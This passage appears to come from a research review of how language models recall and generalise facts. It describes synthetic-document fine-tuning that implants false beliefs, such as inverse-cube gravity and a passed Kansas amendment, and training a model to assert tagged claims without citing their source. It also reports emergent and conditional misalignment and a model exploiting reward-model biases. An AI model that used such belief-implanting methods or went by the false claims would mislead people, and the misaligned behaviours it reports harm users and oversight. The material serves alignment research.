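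The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, yet 26 to 34 percent counted as unknown without written reasoning and 11 or 12 percent with it. The definitions widen the gap between stored and known facts, because one success is enough to count a fact as stored and one failed question is enough to count it as unknown. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. It recovered far fewer of the facts that the model did not seem to have stored, so it probably helped the model find the answer and not just guess better.

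Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. Without it, GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 83 percent of its stored facts and reverse questions about 74 percent. Reasoning reduced this gap to 2 points. When the models could choose from a list, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones. Lin and colleagues had found much the same with invented celebrities. But the facts in this study are real, and a model may have seen some of them in both orders.

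Reasoning also helps when there are no steps to work through, though why it does is less obvious. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons. The first is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of difficult questions was 26.2 percent, compared with 20.6 percent without reasoning. Filler tokens have a similar effect on two-hop questions. Accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then fell.

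The second reason is that related facts help a model find the right one. Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers then removed the statement that gave away the answer, put the other facts in the prompt and turned reasoning off, and the model still answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

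When a model supplies its own facts, false ones can also lead it to a wrong answer. On the difficult questions, reasoning in which every checked fact was correct led to the right answer 41.4 percent of the time, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one fact was false. Harder questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

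Models don't seem to recall facts from their weights as well as they could. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt slightly improved four reasoning models' recall of facts, while the same addition made three of the four slightly worse at math. They then trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to trivia questions. Its score on new trivia questions rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent, and it gained 4.2 points on another set of factual questions and 2.1 on a multi-hop set.

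The reasoning became slightly longer but not clearly better, and the trained model often reached the right answer sooner. Chaudhry and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improves factual answers even when a model writes no reasoning, so part of the gain may come from better direct recall.

### Training a model to think over what it has learned

Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to work out consequences its training text never stated. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on documents about two invented worlds, similar to the gruds and abmes. They then trained it to reason about the first world only. They gave it a few examples of useful reasoning, such as recalling what it knew about a category and following the links, and then rewarded it for correct answers to 974 questions. The comparison models also received reinforcement learning, but without written reasoning.

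On syllogisms, the reasoning model did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. It did almost as well on the second world, which it had not practiced reasoning about, so it had learned a way of using stored facts that wasn't limited to the facts it practiced on. The second world had the same general structure as the first, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the skill would carry over to very different kinds of knowledge.

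Reversals were harder, though the model could often solve them when other facts led indirectly to the answer. When it could only reverse the fact itself, it did much worse than when the documents were in its prompt. The facts about the invented celebrities provided no indirect route, so the model guessed names and checked them. When asked which record-breaking free-diver swam with the Kraken, it went through more than twenty people, recalling what each was known for, before it reached Dominic Mullins and identified him as the match.

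The model uses only the direction it learned in training, as Lin and colleagues' models did with a multiple-choice list, but here it has to generate the candidate names itself. It fails if it doesn't generate the right name or if it recalls the wrong description. In the reasoning about the free-diver, it credited two different people with the same mystery series and two others with discovering the same ancient city, so it had probably mixed some of them up.

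The model found the right name more often over several attempts, but its accuracy on a single attempt remained low. The model had only 120 invented people to consider, and with real people a model would need some other clue to narrow the search.

### Drawing the inferences in advance

Researchers can also have a model work out the consequences of new facts, then train on those consequences. To do this, Lampinen and colleagues had a model reword and reverse each sentence separately, turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". They also put the whole set of documents in its prompt and had it write out what followed from each document in light of the others. When fine-tuned on the original text plus these inferences, Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well on the celebrity reversals as when it was given the documents in its prompt instead, and it did better on many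 of the other tests.

Although the original documents already implied everything in the added text, a simple model in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) shows why adding it can help. It represents knowledge as a table with a row and a column for every entity, and a 1 wherever the language model has memorized a connection. If one document connects A with B and another connects B with C, training on them fills those two cells but leaves the cell for A and C empty. Training on a generated document that discusses A and C together fills it. This simple model assumes that training only memorizes connections, which understates what training does for facts as richly connected as those about eagles and birds.

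Several studies support the general approach:

- *New News* (2025) had Qwen2.5 models write paraphrases, implications, and questions and answers about invented news. The questions and answers helped most. On math and coding, the larger models then did almost as well as with the news in their prompt.
- In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), models with eight billion weights generated their own study material from Wikipedia articles. They answered 66 percent of questions about those articles correctly, about four times as many as after ordinary fine-tuning.
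- *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3 models twenty facts one after another. With every training method, varied statements of a fact helped the models use it in new questions more than repeating one sentence did.

But the benefit does not extend to facts for which no extra inferences were generated. Chaudhry and colleagues generated them for their first invented world but not for the second, and on the second the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. It had learned more conclusions about the first world, but had not learned to draw conclusions itself. The model trained to reason in writing could draw them in both worlds.

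Someone also has to decide in advance which conclusions to write down, as *Latent learning* points out. A thousand facts form almost half a million pairs, and most of them lead to nothing useful. With a retrieved document or a written chain of thought, that decision can wait until somebody asks a question. Stored conclusions may also go out of date. If Lena Hart later became a Canadian citizen, a model trained on the sentence that her head of state is the emperor of Japan might keep repeating it. Further training would have to correct that sentence as well as her citizenship.

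## False facts taught through thousands of documents

Training a model on the consequences of a fact helps it use the fact, and synthetic document fine-tuning does this on a much larger scale. Researchers choose a claim, have a language model write thousands of documents that treat it as true, and train another model on them. The claim is usually false. Safety researchers want to know how a model behaves when it believes, for instance, that nobody is testing it. A false claim also has to compete with what the model learned in pretraining.

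In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model changes when it is trained on documents that assert a false claim. They measured "belief depth", meaning whether the model uses the claim in other tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents real knowledge.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

One of their claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F. Teaching it to a model takes three steps:

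1. Describe a world in which the claim is true. The description runs to several paragraphs and gives background, supporting evidence and some consequences. In this world, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
2. Have a language model write documents set in that world. It first lists types of document, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, then thinks of particular documents of each type, writes them, and criticizes and revises each one.
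3. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tune the model on the mixture, using the same rule as in pretraining.

The web pages keep the model from raising its new subject everywhere. Without them, a model that had learned a false story about the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when a user asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues also put a marker at the start of every document. The model reads the marker but doesn't learn to produce it, so it learns to raise the subject mainly when the marker is there.

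The documents average about 500 tokens, and the text for one claim comes to about 20 million tokens, far more than most of the earlier experiments used. Generating that text cost between $16 and $80. The false belief typically appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

Slocum and colleagues used this method to teach 24 claims, one at a time, to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims by how plausible the model should find them.

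| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

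The first grade includes both the cake claim and the claim that the Berlin Wall was a hoax, so its average covers some very different cases.

The researchers compared training on the documents with two methods that need less computation. The first was prompting. Claude wrote 20 prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best. The second was the editing method AlphaEdit, which needs short statements with a subject and an object. The researchers therefore split each description into single sentences, such as one that changes the best temperature for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F. This puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because a long story loses much of its meaning when it is split up. Giving AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each sentence did not help consistently.

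### Ovens, bakery safety and maintenance budgets

Slocum and colleagues ran three tests of whether the models used the claims without being asked about them. In the first, the model did a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven. In the second, it answered a question about a direct consequence of the claim, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures. In the third, it gave a rough estimate of a quantity that depends on the claim only indirectly, such as how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers left out answers that could have fitted either.

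Training on the documents and putting the claims in the prompt both led models to use most of the claims in all three tests, though less reliably when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do this. One claim was that traders unconsciously favor prices related to the Fibonacci numbers, a discovery the documents credited to an invented researcher, Elena Marconi. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, the model trained on the documents and the model with the claim in its prompt both recommended them and cited Marconi's research. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave general arguments for both sides and didn't mention the claim.

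The models also gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, even though all the documents were in English. By contrast, when Qin and colleagues edited a bilingual model in one language, the change rarely reached the other.

### What happens under challenge

The prompted models did well until someone questioned the claims. In one test, each model read a warning that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, along with an instruction to answer according to what it actually believed. The model with the Kansas claim in its prompt then correctly said that voters had defeated the amendment, as did the AlphaEdit model. The model trained on documents said that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent.

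This comparison somewhat favors training on documents. A prompted model has the suspicious claim in its context, next to the warning, whereas a claim in the weights has no record of its source. The model trained on documents would have to search everything it learned for the false claim.

In a second test, each model had to find the error in a text that supported the claim. The prompted model correctly answered that 59 percent of Kansas voters had rejected the amendment. The model trained on documents gave a confused objection about whether courts were still blocking the resulting abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

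In a third test, another language model argued against the claim for four turns. Models trained on documents usually kept to their position and defended it with details from the invented world. But the opponent's arguments were sometimes weak. In the Kansas debate that Slocum and colleagues published, the opponent mostly complained that such a narrow win could not have had such large effects, and never gave the real result. A full account of the real facts had much more influence, and the models often dropped the false claim when a simulated web search returned one. This doesn't show that they recognized the truth, because the original model was about as willing to accept a false account from the same kind of search.

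More reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues taught six of the claims to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. It gave the false answers about equally often whether it wrote a few words or 1,200 tokens, and it changed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. In one example, it noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes, considered both temperatures and settled on 450°F. This is a kind of repair on reflection, since the model identified a conflict and resolved it, but in favor of the false belief.

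A model might also be playing the part of someone who believes the claim. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend the claims were true. It gave the false answers to ordinary questions, but much less often when it had to scrutinize its reasoning or when a false answer would have caused real harm. Models trained on documents mostly kept asserting the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff, even when harm would follow, so they were probably not pretending to believe those. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), however, holds that role-play remains a concern for beliefs taught this way. It also suggests that whether a belief holds across contexts depends mostly on what the belief is about, and less on how the model acquired it.

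### Inside the model

Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary true and false statements and then applied them to the implanted claims. In models trained on the documents, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most implausible claims. The results were much the same when the claim was only in the prompt, even though the prompted models gave up their claims easily. So these probes don't distinguish a lasting belief from one the model will soon drop.

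In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They used documents to teach a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 false and 20 true claims, and included 20 facts it already knew for comparison. They trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of these 60 subjects, then tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the true claims also came from documents, the probe could not succeed just by detecting that a claim came from artificial text. It classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but missed all five false events set after the cutoff and three of the five set before it.

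Even when the probe classifies a claim as false, the model may still believe it. The researchers found that the probe relied partly on whether something seemed normal or surprising, and the documents often describe their claims as surprising. The probe also relied on a feature that responds to hypothetical scenarios. This is more suggestive of disbelief, because the model may represent some of the claims as true only in an imagined world.

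### The inverse-cube law of gravity

The strangest result concerns a law of physics. According to Newton, two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* attract each other with the force

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *G* is a constant. The documents replaced *r*² with *r*³ and stated that Newton had published this version in 1687. Doubling the distance would then reduce the force to an eighth instead of a quarter.

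The false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law has many consequences. The time a planet takes to go around the Sun would grow with *r*² instead of *r*^1.5, where *r* is its distance from the Sun. Saturn is about 9.6 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so its year would last about 92 Earth years instead of 29. A small disturbance could also send a planet into the Sun or out into space. Slocum and colleagues wrote such detailed descriptions partly because a bare claim leaves questions like these open. A reader who learned only that gravity follows an inverse cube law could not tell whether Earth's year had changed or something else kept it the same.

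After training, the model used the false inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. The law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was false, it correctly identified the law.

The model must therefore have kept some of its original knowledge of gravity, because nothing in the documents would have told it that the inverse-cube law was wrong. But this knowledge made no difference when it solved problems, even though both tasks involved the same law. The problems didn't require it to work out an unnamed entity, as the two-hop questions did, or to produce a fact backward, as the reversal curse tests did.

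The request to find an error may have cued the older knowledge, but it can't have been enough by itself, since it did not help the model with the Kansas claim. The difference is probably due to how much the model had learned beforehand. The inverse-square law appears in many explanations and calculations in pretraining text, whereas the Kansas vote was a single recent event. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in a two-option question explained roughly 60 percent of the variance in success on most tests. The model may also have learned to write like a physics student in one context and a fact-checker in another, which is similar to Hase and colleagues' suggestion that models imitate many authors.

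For the integrated-agent argument, this is a clear failure of general access, because the model used its knowledge that the law is false in one task but not in the other. Reflection can repair the failure temporarily, but the model starts the next conversation with the same divided knowledge. When models criticized a false answer and then answered the question again, they endorsed claims of this grade much less often.

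In another experiment, every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Before training, the model easily recognized such documents as untrustworthy when asked. Training on them still implanted all but the most implausible claims about as well as training on documents without the warning. The training rule doesn't require the model to check a sentence against what it already knows about the source.

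One kind of warning did work. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the claims were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model gave its normal answers, probably because it had learned to give the false ones only when the instruction was present. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training changed how the model plays a role, but not what it says in its own voice.

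### One model for any false fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to treat any claim between special tags in the prompt as known. They generated about 10,000 false claims and trained the open model Qwen3-8B on documents about them. Each document followed a tag containing its claim, so the model learned to write as though the tagged claim were true. They then tested the model on tagged claims it had seen no documents about.

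An answer counted as belief only if the model used the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt in its answer or written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9 percent of the time. The rate was 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after 10,000, so each tenfold increase added about 10 points. The unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which made the test easier. On claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 16 percent after 100 training claims to about 60 percent after 4,000.

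The model also drew conclusions from the claims. When the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, it calculated that the company was 28 years old, assuming the year was 2023. OLMo-2-7B, another model trained in the same way, had to explain why Apple's website puts the founding in Cupertino in 1976. It invented a 2006 rebranding campaign as the cause of the confusion.

These beliefs were weaker under pressure than those from separate training on each claim. In one test, a user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. After both objections, the original model still asserted the tagged claim in 0.6 percent of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47 percent. Models trained on documents about that one claim did so more often.

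The trained model sometimes mentioned the claim's source, writing that "the provided facts state" something. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for following the claim without mentioning its source. This raised the belief rate further, and resistance to the two objections rose to 55 percent. But they warn that the reward was nearly identical to their main measure of belief. A model can earn it by believing the claim, or by going along with the claim without mentioning its source. A high score after this training is therefore weaker evidence of belief than the same score before it. They also used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates internal states into words, and found few words such as "false" or "wrong" in the trained models' states.

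After training on up to 4,000 claims, the larger Qwen3.6-27B followed unseen claims about 90 percent of the time, but at most 20 percent of the time without citing the prompt, so it seems to have learned mostly to obey the tag.

Teaching a model one falsehood through documents can also make it more credulous about other things. Sutradhar and Roger asked 25 such models whether invented entities, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. On average, the models gave "real" a probability of 34 percent, compared with less than 1 percent in the original model and 12 percent in the model trained with tags. None became less sure about real entities. The training therefore also changed beliefs that don't follow from the claim it taught, since a claim about cakes doesn't imply that orrenite exists.

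### Variety or ready-made consequences

There are two possible explanations for the documents' success. Training on a claim in many different settings may connect it with the model's other knowledge, so that the model can work out new consequences itself. Or the documents may already contain the consequences, so that the model only has to recall them.

Slocum and colleagues favor the first. They kept the total at 40,000 but changed how varied the documents were. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the description of the false world. Variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on tasks and estimates that depended on the claim indirectly. They conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the claim with its existing knowledge.

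But more varied documents also cover more consequences of a false fact. A language model that writes a safety manual for bakeries in which cakes bake at 450°F has to cover burns and heatproof gloves. A model trained on that manual learns the answer to a question about bakery safety without having to infer it. Some of the tests were also close to the original descriptions. The description about Fibonacci numbers includes the claim that trading firms build the theory into their algorithms, and one task was to improve a trading algorithm. The paraphrases repeated such claims too, so this overlap can't explain why variety helped, but the extra consequences in the varied documents could.

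An earlier result supports this second explanation, since written-out inferences about one invented world did not help Chaudhry and colleagues' model with another. The experiment with tags doesn't settle the question either. The model must have worked out some consequences of the unseen claims itself, because no documents covered those claims, but it had each claim in its context, where models combine facts more easily.

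The results in other languages are better evidence for the first explanation, since no document gave the answers in Korean. But they show only that the claim spread to other languages, not that the model inferred anything from it. The estimates are harder to explain by recall. One question was how much tuition universities in the northeastern United States earn from degrees that combine psychology and finance. Probably none of the documents answered that, although it is hard to be sure with 40,000 of them.

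Researchers could test whether a model works out a consequence for itself by removing the documents that mention it. For each of three false claims, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* describes a list of 20 beliefs that the claim should make more likely. With a similar list for the cake claim, researchers could delete every document that mentions oven wear, repairs or bakery budgets and train a model on the rest. If the model still gave a higher estimate for maintenance, it would have worked out that consequence without being told.

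## Narrow training that changes behavior widely

Some experiments leave a consequence out of the training text, and the model sometimes acts on it anyway. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the model uses information from its training that the prompt neither contains nor clearly refers to. The same models can also show the failures described earlier. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) noticed the reversal curse while testing whether a model could act on a description it had only read.

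### Acting on a description

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, with no examples of their replies. One chatbot, Pangolin, answers in German, and another, Aardvark, replies to the name of a country with its international calling code. The researchers then gave the model a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether it answered as that chatbot would. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

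After fine-tuning on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 did the right task at most 6 percent of the time. The rate before fine-tuning was 2 percent, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 different wordings of each description, the model did the right task 17 percent of the time. Adding examples of other chatbots at work did not help without the rewordings. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, so here too stating a fact was easier than acting on it.

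In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, and separate documents linked the company to Pangolin. The best model did the right task 9 percent of the time. But with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 answered most questions in German, which is hard to explain unless it had combined information from the two sets of documents.

A weak tendency like this can become strong if later training rewards it. The researchers asked a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, to answer as Pangolin and write a film review. The model earned up to one point for a positive review and ten more for writing in German, which the prompt did not mention. After 500 training steps, models previously trained on text about Pangolin answered in German 88 percent of the time. Models whose earlier training text left Pangolin out never learned to earn the bonus. The description of Pangolin had presumably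 made German answers just likely enough to occur and be rewarded.

Afterward, the models tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The habit had started from a fact about Pangolin but no longer depended on it. Similarly, a machine could keep the goal of maximizing smiles even after learning why its programmers were wrong.

The study also tested whether a model can learn which sources to trust. In the training text, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of these, the text also included unsourced statements that agreed with one of the outlets. When 75 percent of the statements agreed with TechNews, GPT-3 gave the TechNews version for 92 percent of the other chatbots. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that models do this by inferring the hypothesis that best explains the text, in this case that one outlet is reliable.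 Slocum and colleagues' explicit warnings had much less effect, perhaps because nothing else in their training text depended on whether the warnings were true.

### A city that no document names

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between real cities and places with names such as "City 50337". They used that name for Paris and gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometers, but never identified it as Paris in the training documents.

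A single distance only places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second circle usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance determines which is correct. The model had about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers away, and the researchers added errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorized ones.

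Without written reasoning, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. When asked to choose a common local food from a list that included foods of neighboring countries, they gave the right food a probability of 57 percent. Choosing the food required working out the country, so the models were using the inferred fact as one step in answering a two-hop question.

GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of the same statements in its prompt instead of being trained on them, though models can usually use facts more easily from the prompt. The task requires combining many numbers. Training can do this gradually over thousands of steps, but a model can hardly do it in one pass. The result might have been different if the model had written out its reasoning, or with a stronger model, since GPT-4 did better with the statements in its prompt.

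The model also benefits from already knowing roughly where Paris is. Representing City 50337 as Paris improves its predictions for every distance in the training text at once, so training favors that solution.

### Preferences described but never rewarded

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to repeat an experiment by Marks and colleagues. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate even where it doesn't belong.

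The researchers then trained the model on pairs of answers, making it more likely to give the answer that satisfied more of these preferences and less likely to give the other. The pairs covered 46 of the preferences. The researchers removed conversations in which any of five other preferences was relevant, but the trained model satisfied those five more often too. The model must have combined a tendency it learned from the pairs with particular facts it had learned from the documents, because a general tendency to please would hardly produce such arbitrary behavior.

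This is one of the better cases for general access, but the result depended on the training method. When the researchers trained only on the better answers, without comparing them with worse ones, the model satisfied the five held-out preferences less often than after training on the documents alone. They suggest that the filter missed some conversations where a held-out preference was relevant but the answer ignored it, and that training on these answers taught the model to ignore the preference too. In a comparison, both answers would have ignored the preference, so the model would have learned nothing about it.

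The model had also not clearly learned to pursue whatever reward models rate highly. When a news article in the prompt described a new preference, Llama acted on it only slightly more often if the article attributed the preference to a reward model rather than to, say, a mathematician, and the difference was within the margin of error.

### Insecure code and a change of character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave such answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions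 chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a security course.

Nadaf describes two explanations for the wide effect. In the first, the training examples are evidence about who is writing, and the model updates its estimate of the author, which it uses for every subject. Suppose a hostile author is three times as likely as a careful one to supply flawed code without a warning. Each example then triples the odds that the author is hostile. If the code is for a security course, a careful author would supply it too, so the examples barely change the odds. In the second explanation, the training changes parts of the network that also happen to serve unrelated behavior, so the wide effect is a by-product.

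To test them, Nadaf had an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once with an instruction that the speaker is reckless and once that the speaker is careful. The words were identical, so differences between the internal states reflected who the model took to be speaking. The main directions of difference were similar across four unrelated subjects. During harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf then removed the part of each state *h* that lay along these directions:

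*h* ← *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

The columns of *U* are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Removing these directions reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to a model with no harmful training made as many as 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. The structure that produced the effect therefore existed before the harmful training, as the first explanation predicts.

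However, removing these directions also kept the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the result doesn't separate the wide effect from the narrow one. This model also didn't show the contrast with the security course. Its answers were misaligned 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) induced misalignment in four models and found that features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in all of them, while features for refusal and empathetic language became less active.

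Harmless training text can also change a model's behavior widely. Betley and colleagues later used the name "weird generalization" for surprising shifts that can follow from training on innocuous facts that together suggest a particular persona. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on economics questions with defensible but politically slanted answers. Its views on criminal justice and the environment, and its cultural tastes, shifted in the same direction. Only 200 dry questions were needed to produce a broad shift.

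### Telling a fact from a character

At least three things spread in these experiments: a stored fact that the model acts on, a fact it has inferred from many examples, and a change in the character it plays. The controls help distinguish them.

If a model is acting on a stored fact, the behavior should depend on whether the model was trained on documents that state the fact. Berglund and colleagues' models found the German bonus only if their training text had included Pangolin. An inferred fact should apply only to its subject. The same GPT-3.5 model learned that one code stood for Paris and another for Tokyo, so a general bias toward French things can't explain its answers.

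Training can change a model's character without teaching it any new facts. GPT-4o already knew what insecure code was and could already have written bad advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an earlier finding that training a model on some facts can make it more truthful about unrelated ones. The training could not have supplied the unrelated facts, so it must have made the model more inclined to give true answers it already had. Cases like these are weak evidence for general access, because a disposition can spread without the model getting better at using any particular fact.

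Even a change in a model's character can be limited to certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. They also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure code became misaligned when prompts resembled its training text, which means this training was not as harmless as it had seemed. They conclude that models can learn "conditional personas" that depend on small cues.

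A trained behavior seems more likely to stay in its context when that context is far from the model's usual character. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to do things such as mention goblins, each time under one of 15 fixed instructions. The further an instruction moved the model's internal state from its default before training, the more the behavior stayed confined to that instruction afterward (the correlations were 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models).

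They also changed this distance directly by first training a model to respond to a "playful" instruction as it normally would with no instruction, and then training it to flatter users under that instruction. Flattery was more common under the training instruction than under others, but the first step reduced the difference from 26 percentage points to 5.6.

### Why wide effects and failed reversals go together

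Adjusting something that many outputs already share is easier than building a new route from one particular fact. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found evidence for this in Gemma 3 12B. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, and applied it to a single layer. The addition could have done something different for every input, but it mostly pushed the internal state along the same direction:

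*h* ← *h* + *v*

If the score of an output *y* is roughly *u*·*h*, where *u* is that output's vector, adding *v* to *h* changes the score by *u*·*v*. Every output whose vector points partly in the direction of *v* becomes more likely, including outputs that never appeared in the training text. In a model trained to choose safe options, the words closest to *v* included "cautious" and "lowering". Training such a vector directly, without LoRA, also worked.

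For the hidden cities, the vector was added only at the tokens of the code name. Training then has to connect "City 50337" with a concept that pretraining has already connected with a country, a language and a cuisine. Shi's method for Lena Hart's citizenship works in much the same way, by giving later layers a usable representation of Japan.

Reversing a fact about Daphne Barrington is harder because the model has no existing association from her film to her name. Training on the sentence in its original order does not create one, as the toy model of the reversal curse showed.

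This also explains why Treutlein and colleagues' models could invert functions. After learning a function that adds 14 to any number, a model could work out which input gives 20, because it already knew that subtraction undoes addition. But the models could also state a given function's code name. That seems to require a new link from a familiar concept to an arbitrary name, so the explanation is incomplete.

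Training also does not always produce the single vector. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to all layers, the model almost completely failed the tests on hidden cities and functions. They suggest that training a single layer works better because the model is then less able to overfit the training examples.

Where training changes the model also affects how far bad advice spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often five models gave unsafe answers on the subject they were trained on and on other subjects. The two rates followed approximately

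Φ⁻¹(*p*other) = α + βΦ⁻¹(*p*trained)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, if α is −0.5 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers 84 percent of the time on the trained subject would give them about 50 percent of the time on the other.

Changing the length of training or the learning rate mostly moved models along the same line, while training only certain layers changed the line's slope, β. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. This fits the idea of a shared adjustment, since a change in an early layer affects everything the later layers compute. But flattery spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers they trained.

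### How much the results vary

Many of these effects are small or fragile. Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models could infer how biased a coin was from individual flips. Telling a 70 percent chance of heads from an 80 percent chance with reasonable confidence takes at least 122 flips. For 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, comparing the probabilities the models gave the two answers revealed the right one, but their accuracy was low when they were asked for the bias. GPT-3.5 also struggled when each example came from one of two unnamed functions, though it did better than chance.

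Emergent misalignment varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 sets of examples and tested them on eight kinds of bad behavior outside the training subject. If *r* is the rate of a behavior before training and *r*′ the rate afterward, they measured

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A rise from 20 to 60 percent therefore counts as 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost some of its general ability, which may account for part of its score.

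The two newest models changed least, but this may not mean that newer models resist the effect. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the training method left parts of 48 of its 64 layers unchanged. Gemma 4 31B averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception. The results also depend on the questions asked. On Betley and colleagues' eight original questions, the models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00, although other tests showed that their behavior had changed.

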